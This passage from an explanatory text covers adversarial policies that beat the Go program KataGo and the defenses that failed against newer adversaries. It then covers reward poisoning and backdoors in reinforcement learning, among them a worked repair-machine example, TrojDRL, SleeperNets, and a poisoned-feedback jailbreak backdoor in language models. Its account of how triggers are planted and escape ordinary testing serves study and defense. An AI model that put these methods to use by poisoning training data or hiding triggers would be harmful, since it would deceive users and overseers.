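Search can miss the danger to the ring because it evaluates the positions it reaches with the same network. If the ring is still on the board in all of them, the network evaluates all of them incorrectly. In a discounted task, looking k steps ahead shrinks an error in the values to at most γᵏ times its size. Go has no discounting, so γ is 1 and looking ahead does not shrink the error until the search reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly. For the ring, these may come only just before the capture. Most of the search's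 visits also go to moves that the network rates as likely, which do not include moves to save a group that seems safe.

More search does lower the win rate, from 97.3% to 72% in the table, although 50 games are too few to show whether the last tenfold increase made any difference. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so that much search is not a practical defense.

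### The same weakness in other programs

The adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against. Its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it planned for moves that these programs did not make.

People were much better at using the method against other programs. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional almost certain to win. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the method against several more programs, including two whose networks are not public, which shows that an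 attacker can find a weakness in an open program and use it on a closed one.

### Three defenses and the adversaries that beat them

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness:

- KataGo's developers had started a small share of its self-play games from positions with rings. The share was 0.08% in December 2022 and later a few tenths of a percent.
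- The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. During KataGo's turns, 18% of its games were against the latest adversary.
- They trained a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network.

The first two defenses worked well against the adversaries used in training. When KataGo had at least 16 visits, it usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But each defense failed against adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained later. The 27% figure in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research.

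| Victim | New adversary's method | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| the same | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| the same | ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
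| the same | long ring | 512 | 81% |
| the same | long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

In the two-stone gift, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then has to capture one in return. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. KataGo had trained under this rule and even received the forbidden moves as part of its input.

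The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that builds a long ring won 81% of games at 512 visits, after training with less than 5% of its victim's computation, but its win rate at 4,096 visits stopped improving at 4%. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page with games from the study, describes how this adversary first gets KataGo to form bamboo joints, which are usually strong shapes made of pairs of stones with a two-point gap between them. In one game the first joint appears on move 24, and by move 102 KataGo's stones form a large ring.

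The variations look alike to people and are about equally easy to defend against, so a novice who understands one can handle the others. KataGo learned to answer each variation it met in training but could still lose to the next. A table would not have generalized between variations either, since it stores a separate entry for each position. A network is supposed to generalize across similar positions, but KataGo's did so only partly for rings.

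Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to defend against their known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might work, if researchers can find faster ways to produce them. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, because in self-play a program faces only opponents that play like itself.

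### What causes the blind spot?

KataGo's developer, David Wu, suggested that a convolutional network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. Each layer combines information from neighboring points, so information about a large group has to pass from stone to stone. If the group forms a ring, the network might keep counting around it and count the same adjacent empty points twice.

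Convolution is not necessary for this weakness, because a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly, also has it. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues tested lost 78% of games to an adversary fine-tuned against it, and 2.5% to the original adversary at 512 visits. It was weaker than KataGo and needed 32,768 visits to play as well as top human players, so a larger transformer might still avoid the problem.

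Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results from alternating convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 games from the study by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. This supports the idea that network design contributes to the problem. But Ju and colleagues trained these networks on human games rather than by self-play, and tested them on existing games. The KataGo results show that success against a fixed attack is weak evidence of success against a new adversary.

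Self-play is the other likely cause. Strong players seldom build such rings or overlook threats to them, so the training games rarely corrected wrong estimates of these positions. A table of values filled in by self-play would also be unreliable here, although a complete table of exact values for Go would not. The program lacks experience of these positions because of how it trains, and function approximation then gives them confident but wrong values.

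News from 2026 does not settle whether current versions are still vulnerable. Ke Jie, a former world number one, said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, weak-looking moves, but he named no tested version (凤凰网, *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式*, 2026). A month earlier, Shin Jin-seo had beaten KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) describes calm play for territory in the deciding game, so this match is not evidence about adversarial policies.

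### Poisoning an exact table

The agents described so far learned from uncorrupted data. In a poisoning attack, an attacker corrupts the rewards or observations an agent learns from, and the agent can keep making bad choices after the corruption stops. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets of attack: the environment, observations, actions, rewards and policies.

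Poisoning can also affect methods that don't use a neural network. Suppose someone falsifies the machine's records so that running it when Worn seems to earn 6.5 a step instead of 4. The next table compares the two rules for a Worn machine. Under both rules, the operator runs the machine when it is Good.

| Rule when Worn | V(Good), false records | V(Worn), false records | V(Good), true rewards | V(Worn), true rewards |
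|---|---|---|---|---|
| repair | 77.12 | 64.41 | 77.12 | 64.41 |
| run | 77.50 | 65.00 | 61.43 | 40.00 |

According to the records, "never repair" is now optimal. An operator who follows it actually earns 4 a step in the long run instead of 7.5. Tabular Q-learning would converge to this policy even if it met every condition of Watkins and Dayan's theorem. The theorem guarantees convergence to the optimal values of the process that produced the data, and here that process includes the attacker.

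Any increase above 2.44, the action gap for a Worn machine, is enough. Overstating the cost of a repair also works, but the cost has to rise by 10.29. The false reward for running counts at every step the machine keeps running, whereas the false cost counts only once when the operator considers a repair. The attacker can also leave all the rewards alone and falsify the recorded transitions. If Good machines seem to wear out after more than five runs in nine instead of one in five, repair no longer looks worthwhile.

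A small change to every record is hard to notice. But if the attacker can alter only one in ten of the rewards for running a Worn machine, they must raise each of those by at least 24.4 to change the policy. The altered rewards would then be more than 28, which stands out among rewards of 4.

In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, Yuzhe Ma and colleagues (2019) studied attacks on a learner that estimates an MDP from a fixed set of records and then computes the best policy. The attacker changes only the rewards, to make the learner adopt a particular policy. If the learner uses a table, such an attack is always possible, and finding the smallest sufficient change is a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning*, Amin Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) extended the analysis to attackers who change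 rewards or transition probabilities, and to agents that learn while acting. They gave bounds on how much the attacker has to change.

Both results concern learners without function approximation, so poisoning is possible even when the learner uses a table instead of a network.

### What shared weights add

A false record directly changes one entry in a value table, and bootstrapping passes the error on to states that lead to the affected state. When a neural network estimates the values instead, the record changes weights that all states share, so it can also alter the estimates for states with no connection to it in the MDP.

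Suppose the machine has a warning light unrelated to wear. The operator's formula for the value of running has one number for Good, one for Worn, and a weight u that it adds when the light is on. In the records, the light comes on very rarely and only when the machine is Good. Each time, the attacker has added 3 to the reward for running, so u settles at about 3. When the light later comes on while the machine is Worn, the formula gives running a value of 61.97 + 3 = 64.97, compared with 64.41 for repairing. The operator therefore runs the machine, even though the attacker didn't alter any records of Worn machines.

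This is a backdoor, a hidden response to a trigger that the attacker chose. While the light is off, the operator acts optimally and earns the usual 7.5 a step, so ordinary tests don't detect the backdoor. A table can contain a backdoor too, but the attacker has to corrupt the entry for each state with the light on. The factory with 20 machines has about a million such states, whereas a single false weight in the formula affects all of them.

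Approximation thus gives the attacker more influence and makes the result harder to detect. An inspector can read a small table and see that the light wrongly changes the value of running. A deep network spreads the same association over many weights, and someone who doesn't know the trigger is unlikely to find it by testing inputs.

### From altered frames to backdoors

*Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes an early experiment on poisoning deep networks, in which an attacker made small changes to the frames that a DQN received while it was learning Pong. The attacker could not change the score, which determined the rewards, or see the network's weights. The changes were meant to alter the estimated value of the next frame, which Q-learning uses in its target, so that the network would learn a policy designed to lose.

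The agent's reward soon fell below that of an agent trained on normal frames, and it kept losing for the rest of the experiment. Because the attacker altered the frames throughout, the losses could reflect a lasting change in the policy or only the immediate effect of false observations, which can defeat a well-trained agent too. A test on clean frames after training would have distinguished the two.

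Later work on backdoors makes that separation, because the attacker wants the agent to play normally until the trigger appears. In *TrojDRL*, Panagiota Kiourti and colleagues (2020) put a small patch on some screens in an Atari agent's training data and changed the associated rewards. Altering as little as 0.025% of the training data was enough to implant a backdoor. The trained agents played about as well as usual on normal screens, but the patch made them play badly or take an action the attacker had chosen.

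Ethan Rathbun and colleagues (2024), in *SleeperNets*, proved that earlier attacks of this kind fail in some MDPs. A fixed bonus for the attacker's action may be too small to outweigh the later rewards the agent loses by taking it, as a bonus of 2 would be for running a Worn machine. Their method adjusts the false rewards to the values the agent is learning. In the limit, it guarantees that the agent takes the attacker's action when triggered and behaves normally otherwise, and in tests on six environments it succeeded more often than earlier methods. The guarantee concerns optimal policies in the altered process, so better approximation would make the agent learn the backdoor more reliably.

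Language models can acquire backdoors through the human judgements that supply their rewards. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023), Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr added a secret word to some prompts and reversed the judgements for those prompts, so that harmful answers counted as better. The resulting model gave harmful answers to prompts that contained the word, including new ones. The attacker had to corrupt roughly 5% of the judgements for the backdoor to survive the whole training process, although a much smaller share was enough to mislead the reward model trained on those judgements. Corrupting 5% is hard if many people supply the judgements independently, but easier for someone who controls a large part of the data.
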